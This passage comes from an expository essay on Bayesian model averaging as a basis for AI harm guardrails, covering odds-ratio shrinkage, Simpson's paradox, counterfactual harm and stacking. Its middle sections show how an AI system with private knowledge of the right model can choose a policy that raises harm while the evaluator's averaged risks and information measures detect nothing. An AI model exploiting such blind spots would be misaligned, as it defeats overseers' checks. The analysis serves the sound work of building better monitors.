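| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.794 and 0.955 | 0.5 and 0.874 | 7.0 times |
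| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.988 | 0.5 and 0.744 | 2.9 times |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.083 and 0.999 | 0.5 and 0.541 | 1.2 times |

Measuring the increase in percentage points avoids this problem. In the third row, the action adds 40 points in one model and 8.8 in the other, and the average rises by 24.4 points, halfway between them.

The shrinkage makes a check based on excess log-odds lopsided. Suppose that the check blocks an action if it multiplies the odds of harm by $k$ or more, where $k>1$, so that the threshold on excess log-odds is $\ln k$. Multiplying the odds of a probability $p$ by $k$ gives the probability

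$$g(p)=\frac{kp}{1+(k-1)p}$$

An action passes the check in model $M_i$ exactly when $q_i<g(p_i)$. The slope of $g$ is $k/(1+(k-1)p)^2$, which falls as $p$ rises, so the curve bends downward. For such a curve, Jensen's inequality says that the average of the heights is at most the height at the average:

$$\sum_i w_i\,g(p_i)\;\le\; g\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big)$$

If the action passes in every model, then $\sum_i w_i q_i < \sum_i w_i\,g(p_i)$. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged risk is therefore below $g\big(\sum_i w_i p_i\big)$, so the action also passes in the average. If the action fails in every model, then $\sum_i w_i q_i \ge \sum_i w_i\,g(p_i)$, but the averaged risk can still be below $g\big(\sum_i w_i p_i\big)$, in which case the action passes in the average.

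With $k=5$ and the baselines of 0.1 and 0.9, the action fails in the first model because its risk of 0.5 exceeds $g(0.1)\approx 0.357$, and in the second because its risk of 0.988 exceeds $g(0.9)\approx 0.978$. But the averaged risk of 0.744 is below $g(0.5)\approx 0.833$, so the action passes after averaging. Under the convexity test, passing is a convex property and failing is not. An action that fails in every model can therefore pass after averaging, but an action that passes in every model can't fail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses a threshold of this kind in its guardrail.

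Epidemiologists call the same effect non-collapsibility of the odds ratio when it occurs across groups of patients rather than candidate models. A measure is collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the groups (*Regression and Causality*, 2020). *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) gives weights that make the risk difference and the risk ratio collapsible and shows that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. In a worked example in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), the odds ratio is 5 in both groups of patients but 4.1 for all patients together. The odds ratio for all patients can even lie outside the range of the groups' odds ratios, as in a synthetic example in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*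 (2023).

*Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that if all groups share the same log odds ratio but differ in their baseline risks, the log odds ratio for the whole population is strictly closer to zero. This shrinkage grows with the distance between the baselines, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates with a step-by-step calculation. It also depends on the groups' weights. In an example from *Rothman diagrams* (2023), two age groups share an odds ratio of 1.537, and the overall odds ratio is lowest, at 1.229, when 48.4% of the population belongs to the younger group.

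*Rothman diagrams* treats non-collapsibility as a lesser threat than effects that differ between groups, which can more easily cause large errors and reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Differing effects are also the greater threat when candidate models are averaged. If an action increases risk in every model, it also increases risk in the average, so shrinkage alone never makes a harmful action look protective. Averaging can make it look protective only if the action reduces risk in some of the models and those models have enough weight.

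Shrinkage is also slight when harm is rare in every model, because the odds of a rare event are almost equal to its probability. If the baseline probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01 and the odds rise ninefold in both models, the odds calculated from the average probability rise 8.7-fold. If the baselines are 0.001 and 0.9, those odds rise only 1.2-fold, so a single pessimistic model can mask a large proportional increase.

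Ratios of probabilities are collapsible, but a pessimistic model can also dominate them. Averaging weights each model's ratio by $w_i p_i$, so models with a higher baseline probability of harm count for more. Suppose an action raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.009 in one model and leaves it at 0.1 in the other. With equal weights, the averaged probability rises only 8%, from 0.0505 to 0.0545.

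Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would preserve the ninefold rise in the odds. With baselines of 0.1 and 0.9, the average log-odds are 0 without the action and 2.20 with it, the same increase as in each model. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) presents the same idea as a geometric odds ratio, which preserves any odds ratio that all the groups share.

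### An observed action can appear to have the opposite effect

An action that lowers the risk in both models can appear to raise it if an evaluator observes the AI system's choice of action instead of setting the action.

Suppose an AI system can shut down part of a chemical plant as a precaution. In the safe model, the probability of harm is 0.01 with the shutdown and 0.02 without it. In the dangerous model, it is 0.3 with the shutdown and 0.4 without it. The system orders the shutdown 10% of the time if the safe model is right and 90% if the dangerous model is right.

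| Probability of harm | With the shutdown | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Dangerous model | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average after observing the choice | 0.271 | 0.058 |
| Average under do() | 0.155 | 0.21 |

Seeing the shutdown raises the weight of the dangerous model from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average risk of harm is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.271. Seeing no shutdown lowers that weight to 0.1, so the average risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058. An evaluator comparing these figures would conclude that the shutdown adds 21.3 percentage points of risk. Under do(), both weights stay at 0.5, and the shutdown reduces risk by 5.5 points.

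This is another case of Simpson's paradox, but in the opposite direction from the patch, which looked protective although it raised the risk on both kinds of network. A guardrail that treated the action as evidence of danger would block a precaution because the system tends to take it in dangerous situations.

This can happen even when the system's choices are not very informative about which model is right. Suppose the system orders the shutdown with probability $t$ if the dangerous model is right and $1-t$ if the safe model is right. The observed risk is then $0.01+0.29t$ with the shutdown and $0.4-0.38t$ without it. The shutdown looks harmful once $t$ exceeds about 0.58, which is not far above 0.5, where the choice carries no information.

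For a single plant, the paradox fades as data show which model is right. In records pooled from many plants, some safe and some dangerous, the paradox persists unless the evaluator separates the safe plants from the dangerous ones.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) gives a medical version with hypothetical data. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive a drug die, compared with 14 who do not receive it. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. The drug slightly raises the death rate, but it looks highly protective in the second group because terminal patients avoid it.

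### An AI system that knows which model is right

Using do(a) avoids the error in the shutdown example, but it introduces a different one if the AI system has information that the evaluator lacks. For example, it might have inspected the software or read logs that the evaluator hasn't seen, and might choose its action based on what it found.

Acting has opposite effects in models A and B. An evaluator who asks about fixed actions gets 0.2 for both. A policy is a rule for what the system will do in each situation, and here it can depend on which model is right.

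| Policy | Harm if A is right | Harm if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Always abstain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Act only if A is right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Act only if B is right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The informed system can make harm three times as likely under one policy as under another, although the evaluator sees no difference between the actions. The averaged belief does reveal this if the evaluator asks about policies. Writing $\pi(a \mid M_i)$ for the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ when model $M_i$ is right, the calculation is

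$$P(H \mid do(\pi))=\sum_i w_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid M_i)\,P_i(H\mid do(a))$$

The models keep their original weights because the evaluator's choice of which policy to deploy is not evidence about which model is right. The system's later choice of action is evidence, and the formula accounts for it. In the shutdown example, the system's policy gives an averaged risk of 0.1645, below the 0.21 from never shutting down but above the 0.155 from always shutting down.

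Suppose a system chooses between two actions and knows which model is right. The difference between the highest and lowest averaged risks it can produce is the mean absolute influence from the triangle inequality, $\sum_i w_i|q_i-p_i|$. In each model, the most harmful policy picks the action with the higher probability of harm and the least harmful policy picks the other, so their risks differ by $|q_i-p_i|$. The weighted average of these differences is 0.2 in the example. A system that doesn't know which model is right can change the averaged risk by at most $|\sum_i w_i(q_i-p_i)|$, which is zero here. The difference between these two quantities is the extra control over harm that comes from knowing the model.

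A system that identifies the right model 75% of the time has partial control over the averaged risk, which is 0.25 under its harmful policy and 0.15 under its protective policy. An evaluator who doesn't know what the system knows can still compute the worst case by taking the higher of $p_i$ and $q_i$ in each model and averaging the results, which gives 0.3.

Bengio and colleagues point out in *Safety from Honesty* that many answers, each acceptable on its own, could together have a larger effect on harm. They define a separate measure of risk for the whole deployment policy.

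### Measuring influence in bits

Mutual information can be used to track the influence that disappears from the average. Let $A$ be the action, $H$ whether harm occurs, and $M$ the correct model. The mutual information $I(A;H)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about harm, in bits, from learning the action. It is zero exactly when $A$ and $H$ are independent. The conditional mutual information $I(A;H\mid M)$ is the same average reduction for someone who already knows which model is correct.

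The chain rule for information allows two ways to split up what the action reveals about harm and the model together:

$$I(A;H,M)=I(A;M)+I(A;H\mid M)=I(A;H)+I(A;M\mid H)$$

If the action is independent of the model, for instance because the evaluator sets it by tossing a coin, then $I(A;M)=0$ and

$$I(A;H\mid M)=I(A;H)+I(A;M\mid H)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the action carries at least as much information about harm within the models as in the average. The difference, $I(A;M\mid H)$, is the information the action gives about the model once the outcome is known.

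For models A and B, with a coin toss for the action, $I(A;H\mid M)$ is about 0.047 bits, $I(A;H)$ is zero, and $I(A;M\mid H)$ is about 0.047 bits. Someone who sees only that harm occurred learns nothing about the model, because harm has a probability of 0.2 in both. But the weight of model A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if harm occurred after the system acted, and falls to 0.25 if it occurred after the system abstained. In an experiment, the evaluator can therefore uncover the hidden influence only by recording both the actions and the outcomes.

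If the action depends on the model, $I(A;M)$ is no longer zero, and the action and harm can share more information under the average than they do within the models. For the plant shutdown, $I(A;H)$ is about 0.064 bits, while $I(A;H\mid M)$ is about 0.002 bits. Most of the association between the shutdown and harm arises because the shutdown is evidence about the plant.

Both measures can fail to detect an informed AI system's influence on harm. If the system acts only when model A is right, harm has a probability of 0.3 whether it acts or abstains, so $I(A;H)$ is zero. Within each model, the system always makes the same choice, so $I(A;H\mid M)$ is zero too. Yet this policy makes harm as likely as the system can make it. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the policy with other policies, because the system's actions are not correlated with harm.

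### Harm that would not otherwise have happened

Even a single model's probabilities can hide opposite effects, because they are averages over cases. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while half of the patients treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated.

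Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing the outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ the default, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility, the counterfactual harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, and a matching formula for benefit counts only those in which it would have been worse. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximizes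 expected utility is indifferent between them.

Richens and colleagues make an agent prefer treatment 1 by subtracting the counterfactual harm, multiplied by a chosen factor, from its utility. They tried this on a dose-response model for the drug aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of randomized trials. A factor of 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A reduced dose could cut the expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials couldn't observe directly.

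A penalty on variance is a poor substitute. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return, multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, or cancel it. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10. It reduces or even cancels the investment instead, because the penalty doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses that would have occurred anyway.

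Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the person's utility, any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome leads to needlessly harmful choices in some environment, even if the agent retrains there. The proof constructs a set of environments in which each action's outcome probabilities stay the same across environments but its counterfactual harm differs. Each action therefore gets the same score in all of them, so the less harmful action cannot score higher in every one.

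Their definition is contested. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. A comparison with the drone doing nothing finds no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway, but Beckers and colleagues argue that the drone did harm them. Their test of causation can hold other facts fixed, such as the rebels' attack never having taken place. They also count an outcome as harmful only if it is worse than a chosen default utility. People can disagree about that default, as they do about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life.

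In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and all of them count as harmed, including those the disease would have killed. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every available option, not just with no treatment, so a patient who dies under treatment 1 counts as harmed if treatment 2 would have cured them. Treatment 1 also kills 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have had an 80% chance of curing them, which gives 16%. Richens and colleagues reply that this approach attributes harm to some harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple models.

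Beckers and colleagues also warn about adding up expected harm. A policy certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of the same harm, but many people find the first more troubling. An averaged probability of harm also omits this difference.

Much of the disagreement about whether an AI system influenced a harm concerns the baseline. A system that lets a preventable harm happen has no influence on it if the baseline is abstaining, but does if the baseline includes the best available alternative. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues avoid choosing between these accounts by requiring only that harm be an event that either happens or doesn't.

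### What averaged risks leave open

No experiment can show what happens to the same case both with and without an action. The probability that an action causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened therefore depends on more than the risks under each action. Tian and Pearl worked out how much those risks reveal. They considered every joint distribution of the two outcomes, with and without the action, that fits the known risks and found the highest and lowest values by linear programming. If the risk is $p$ without the action and $q$ with it, the probability $C$ that harm would occur with the action but not without it satisfies

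$$\max(0,\;q-p)\;\le\;C\;\le\;\min(q,\;1-p)$$

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow them without more data or further assumptions. The risk of death is 0.5 without treatment and 0.2 with either treatment, so $C$ lies between 0 and 0.2 for both. Treatment 1 has $C = 0$ and treatment 2 has $C = 0.1$, although their survival rates are the same. When the true causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the harm, which guarantees the intended degree of caution.

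Averaging the models before bounding $C$ widens the bounds. For models A and B, the averaged risk is 0.2 both with and without the action, so $C$ could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Within model A, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so $C$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Within model B, it lies between 0 and 0.1. Averaging these bounds gives a range of 0.1 to 0.2. The averaged risks alone can't rule out that the action never causes harm, but we can conclude from the separate models that it causes harm with a probability of at least 10%. This lower bound is $U$, the weighted sum of the increases in risk, which cancel against the decreases when the risks are averaged.

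Bounds calculated model by model are never wider than bounds calculated from the average, because the lower bound is convex in the risks and the upper bound is concave. Statisticians get the same advantage by dividing patients into groups. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses patients' measured characteristics to derive narrower bounds. Partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow them, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) gives a single formula for actions and outcomes with more than two possible values and proves that its bounds are sharp.

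Records of what people chose for themselves can add information that an experiment lacks. In Tian and Pearl's drug example, suppose that 1,000 patients chose the drug and 1,000 avoided it, and that 2 users and 28 non-users died. The death rate without the drug in the trial was 14 per 1,000, so 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so apart from sampling error, both users who died would have survived without the drug, even though users had a much lower death rate than non-users.

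The same reasoning can reveal harm caused by an informed AI system. Suppose that model A is right at 100 sites and model B at another 100, and that the AI system can tell which are which but the evaluator cannot. The system acts only where model A is right, and harm occurs at 30 of the 100 sites where it acts and 30 of the 100 where it abstains. In a separate trial that assigns the action at random, the rate of harm is 20% with or without the action. Taken alone, neither the system's record nor the trial shows a difference between acting and abstaining. But the trial implies that harm would have occurred at about 40 of the 200 sites if the system had abstained everywhere. The sites where it did abstain account for 30 of these, which leaves 10 among the sites where it acted. So at least 20 of the 30 harms at those sites would not have happened if the system had abstained.

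## The case for trusting the averaged belief

A Bayesian can trust the averaged belief while admitting that it lacks properties that all the candidate models share. She can argue that a model describes how a system behaves, while the average describes what somebody who doesn't know which model is right should expect. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely, she should expect heads with probability 50%, even though neither kind of coin lands heads half the time.

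### Chances and degrees of belief

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), distinguishes two kinds of probability, chance and credence. Chance belongs to the world. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it. Credence is a person's degree of belief. Lewis's Principal Principle connects the two:

$$C(A \mid X E) = x$$

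Here $C$ is any reasonable initial credence function, $X$ is the proposition that the chance of $A$ is $x$, and $E$ is admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on $A$ only through $A$'s chance. For example, earlier tosses of a coin are admissible evidence about the next toss, but a witness's report of that toss's outcome is not, because it bears on the outcome directly.

Lewis then considers somebody who is unsure of a coin's chance of heads. Her credence is 27% that the chance is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should therefore be

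$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62$$

This is the averaging formula, with her credences as the weights. She is certain that the coin's chance of heads is not 62%, since all three hypotheses rule that out.

*Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* mentions that Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant. He did so because of a problem that arises if chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, since the chances then allow some futures in which they would have been different. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* reports that philosophers have not settled how to respond to this problem. For a single coin toss, the variant gives practically the same answer as the original.

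### Dependence as evidence

Suppose the tosses are independent under each of the three hypotheses. They are not independent in the averaged belief, where one head raises the credence in heads on the next toss from 62% to 68%. Someone certain that the chance was 62% would stay at 62% after any number of heads. Lewis calls this kind of uncertainty resilient. Someone unsure of the chance should not have resilient uncertainty, because the first head is evidence for the hypothesis that the chance is 80%. The number of earlier heads affects her credence, but the order of the tosses still does not, because averaging preserves exchangeability.

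An evaluator who insisted on independence would have to ignore this evidence, which can lose value. For example, the AI system's harm rate is either 0.001 or 0.1 per deployment, with equal weight on each. Each deployment gains 1 unit, each harm loses 15 units, and the operator can run up to 100 deployments.

| Expected value | Full mixture | Known rate of 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 100 deployments | 24 | 24 |
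| Stop after the first harm | 44 | 5 |

Under the full mixture, stopping after the first harm is the better policy. If the low rate is right, the system completes about 95 deployments on average and gains 94 units. If the high rate is right, it stops after about 10 and loses 5 units. With a known rate of 0.0505, a harm is not evidence about later deployments, each of which is still worth 0.24 units on average, so stopping loses value. An operator who treated the deployments as independent would therefore continue after the first harm and gain 20 fewer units on average than one who stopped.

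### Better in every model

Averaging also preserves any ranking of two actions on which all the models agree, provided that they share one utility function and the same weights apply to both actions. Causal decision theory meets the second condition by the way it calculates expected utility. A handout by Joyce (2009) gives the formula:

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

Each $K$ is a "dependency hypothesis", which specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. A candidate model that gives the probability of each outcome under do(a) can serve as one. The agent weights each $K$ by $P(K)$, not $P(K \mid A)$. As Joyce puts it, agents should choose actions that causally promote desirable outcomes, even if those actions are evidence of bad outcomes that they don't cause. The precautionary shutdown of the chemical plant is such an action.

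Averaging also preserves a minimum advantage. If $A$ is better than another action $B$ by at least 3 units in every model, it is better by at least 3 units on average, whatever the weights are. Two evaluators with very different priors will therefore agree that $A$ is better, but they may disagree on how much better, because the exact margin depends on the weights.

An action can't be best on average if one particular alternative beats it in every model. But if a different alternative beats it in each model, it may still be best on average.

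### Best in no model, best on average

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses an example that goes back to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking a shaft saves everyone in it but sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns. The last column of the table gives both locations equal weight.

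| Miners saved | All in shaft A | All in shaft B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, which saves nine of the ten miners. Yet in each model, blocking the shaft the miners are in would save all ten. "Blocking neither is not the best action" is therefore true in both models but false under the average. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is $w$, blocking A saves $10w$ miners on average and blocking B saves $10(1-w)$, so blocking neither is best whenever $w$ is between 10% and 90%. When the two shafts are equally likely, blocking neither saves four more miners in expectation than blocking either one.

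In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) uses the miners to reject the rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be best. Blocking neither shaft has no chance of being the best act, while blocking shaft A has a 50% chance. Acting on the most probable model has the same fault. If the evidence puts the miners in shaft A with probability 60%, a rescuer who assumes they are there will block shaft A and expect to save ten people. Blocking shaft A would save six on average, with a 40% chance that all ten die. This is the kind of over-confident decision that Hoeting and colleagues warn about.

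*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes a medical case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor named Jill can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill can't tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

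Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −10,000, ignoring the small chance that drug A does nothing. With equal weights, drug A is worth 90, while B and C are each worth (100 − 10,000)/2 = −4,950. Jill should prescribe B or C only if she is more than 99.9% sure that it is the cure. If the wrong drug were harmless and only slightly less effective than A, worth 85, then B and C would each be worth 92.5 and she should gamble on one of them. Within each model, the three drugs rank in the same order in both versions. Allan Gibbard, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, makes the general point that a choice under uncertainty depends on how much better or worse the options are in each possible case, as well as on how they rank.

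The miners case also shows why what holds in each model does not always hold overall. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A. If the miners are in shaft B, they ought to block shaft B. It seems to follow that they ought to block one shaft or the other, but this is false. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by giving up modus ponens for conditionals like these, so that "if P then Q" and "P" together need not imply "Q". Parfit instead distinguishes what is objectively right, which is what an agent ought to do given all the relevant facts, from what is subjectively right, which is what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Blocking neither shaft is objectively wrong but subjectively right. Parfit argues that subjective rightness should guide decisions, because people can aim at the truth only through what they have reason to believe.

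Mason reports that Fred Feldman disagrees. In a case with the same structure as Jill's, Feldman insists that the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best. Mason rejects Feldman's view but agrees that the example alone doesn't refute it. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that an adviser who knows the miners' location can properly tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The averaging formula gives the same answer once the rescuers have the adviser's information, because the weight on shaft A is then 1. Blocking it saves ten miners, one more than the rescuers would save without that information.

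A case by Holly Smith, which Mason also describes, is harder for a defender of averaging. A doctor is choosing among three treatments and knows the worst possible outcome of each, but none of the probabilities. These outcomes are losing the use of the left hand, the right hand, or a foot, and losing the use of the foot is the mildest. A better-informed colleague tells him only that the treatment risking the foot does not have the best prospects. He might still reasonably choose it. A Bayesian would say he should form his own probabilities, however rough. Anyone who thinks he has no basis for doing so must also doubt that averaging can guide him.

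### Influence that the average hides

The averaged belief gives the network patch no influence on the chance of an outage, although each model gives it an influence of five percentage points. A defender of averaging can reply that zero is the correct answer to one question, namely how much installing the patch should change the expected chance of an outage. An evaluator who wants to know how strongly outages depend on the patch has asked the wrong question. She should instead consult the joint belief about the model and the outcome:

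$$P(M_i, H \mid do(a)) = w_i\,P_i(H \mid do(a))$$

The averaged risk is the sum of these terms. Before summing them, she can compute the mean absolute influence, or the risk from a policy that depends on which model is right.

This reply succeeds if the evaluator has the joint belief, but she cannot recover the separate terms from the averaged risks alone. For example, the averaged risk could be 10% both with and without the patch because the patch does nothing in either of two models, or because it raises the risk by 5 points in one and lowers it by 5 points in the other.

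The averaged risks do limit how much influence they can hide. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the risks without and with the action in model $M_i$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their averages. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $|q_i-p_i|$ can be no larger than $p_i+q_i$ and no larger than $2-p_i-q_i$. Averaging over the models gives

$$|\bar q-\bar p| \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,|q_i-p_i| \;\le\; \min(\bar p+\bar q,\; 2-\bar p-\bar q)$$

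For the patch, the mean absolute influence could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points. It would be 20 points if an outage were certain with the patch and impossible without it in one model with a 10% weight, the reverse were true in another model with a 10% weight, and the remaining models gave no chance of an outage. If both averaged risks were 50%, the mean absolute influence could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, so knowing them would not narrow the range. If both were 0.1%, it could be at most 0.2 points. Low averaged risks thus give some reassurance, although 0.2 points may still be too much if the harm is a catastrophe.

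For some decisions, the averaged risks are all that an evaluator needs. If an action brings a benefit $b$ and harm costs $c$ in every model, acting is better than abstaining on average when

$$b > c\,(\bar q-\bar p)$$

This calculation uses nothing else about the models. It covers a single choice between fixed actions, with no opportunity to learn more first. When there are further choices to make, the averaged risk of one deployment is not enough to choose the best policy. The operator who could stop after the first harm faced a 5.05% risk in the first deployment under both the full mixture and the known rate, but the best policy differed between the two.

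### When the true model is missing

The other main objection is that the true model may not be among the candidates. Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, but each candidate model assigns to the class exactly the points inside one circle. A majority vote among the three models is always correct, but Bayesian model averaging does not converge to this vote. As data arrive, it shifts its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the training set grows. According to Minka, a difference between error rates of 20% and 19.99% is enough for the better model to end up with all the weight.

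Minka does not consider this a flaw in Bayes' rule. Each weight is the probability that a single model produced all the data, and in this example none did. To find the best combination, one has to make the combinations themselves the candidate models. Averaging over these would converge to the equal vote.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish the "M-closed" case, in which the true model is among the candidates, from the "M-open" case, in which it isn't and nobody can write it down. Averaging suits the closed case, but in the open case it eventually selects the single candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth.

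They propose stacking for the open case. For each observation $y_i$, the statistician fits every model to the rest of the data, written $y_{-i}$, and records the probability that each model then gives to $y_i$. The stacking weights are the ones that give the observations the highest average log probability:

$$\max_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

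Leaving out $y_i$ prevents a model from getting credit for predicting an observation it was fitted to. Under mild conditions, the weights converge to those of the best-predicting combination. Based on simulations and applications to real data, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) compares the two methods again and describes combining predictions as more stable and flexible than selecting one model.

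The earlier pair of biased coins shows the difference. One candidate gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, but this time the true probability is 0.55. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds on the 0.6 model are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the averaged forecast is almost 60%. Stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, for a forecast of exactly 55%. More data would drive the averaged forecast closer to 60%, while the stacked forecast would settle at 55%.

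However, the stacking weights are not probabilities that the models are right. If we treated them that way, there would be a 0.75 probability that every toss has a 0.6 chance of heads, and a 0.25 probability that every toss has a 0.4 chance. The probability of ten heads in a row would then be 0.46%, but the true figure is 0.25%. Stacking improves the forecast for each toss, but Lewis's justification for averaging no longer applies, because the weights don't measure anyone's credence.

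Stacking also can't produce a forecast outside the range of the candidates. If the coin's true chance of heads were 0.7, the closest stacking could get would be 0.6. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) mentions that weighted averages also can't reproduce convolutions, the distributions of sums of independent quantities. If an outage lasts as long as two successive repairs, and each model describes the length of only one repair, no weighting of the two models will give the right distribution of outage lengths.

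Yao and colleagues would prefer to avoid both methods and build a larger model that includes the candidates as special cases, though they acknowledge that this can take a lot of work. For the coin, the larger model would allow any chance of heads between 0 and 1. Lewis similarly requires a reasonable initial credence function to give some credence to every consistent theory of chance, so an ideal reasoner can't leave out the true model. An actual evaluator has a finite list, so she can approach this standard but might still leave out the true model.

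Even if the true model is on the list, the weights can depend heavily on assumptions that hardly affect the forecasts. In an example by Yao and colleagues, a model has a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of 10. Widening the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the estimate of the parameter but divides the model's likelihood by about 10. If the conflict model of the patch had such a parameter, its weight would fall from 50% to 9%. The averaged chance of an outage with the patch would then fall from 10% to 5.9%, and the patch would appear to reduce the risk.

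Only someone with the models and the data can use these remedies. After 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the averaged forecast is 60%, but the number of heads is more than three standard deviations below the 600 that forecast implies. An evaluator would see from the record of tosses that something was wrong, but not from the 60% figure alone, unless she could compare many such forecasts with their outcomes.

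Stacking gives even less help with actions that nobody has tried. If the conflict and repair models make the same predictions about an unpatched network, every choice of weights gets the same score on that network's records. Stacking then cannot determine the weights, so the combined risk of installing the patch could be anything from 5% to 15%. Bayes' rule gives 10%, but only because it keeps the prior weights. An evaluator who sees only the 10% cannot tell whether it comes from thousands of trial installations or from a prior that no observation has tested.

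## The case for summaries that keep what every model agrees on

If one of the candidate models is right, then anything on which they all agree is true. For example, if two safeguards fail independently in every model, then they fail independently in reality, yet in the averaged belief the failure of one raises the probability that the other fails. Critics of averaging conclude that agreement among models is information that a summary should preserve. Most of this debate is about combining experts' opinions, but the results carry over if each candidate model is treated as an expert and its posterior weight as that expert's weight.

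### Laddaga's objection and the racehorse reply

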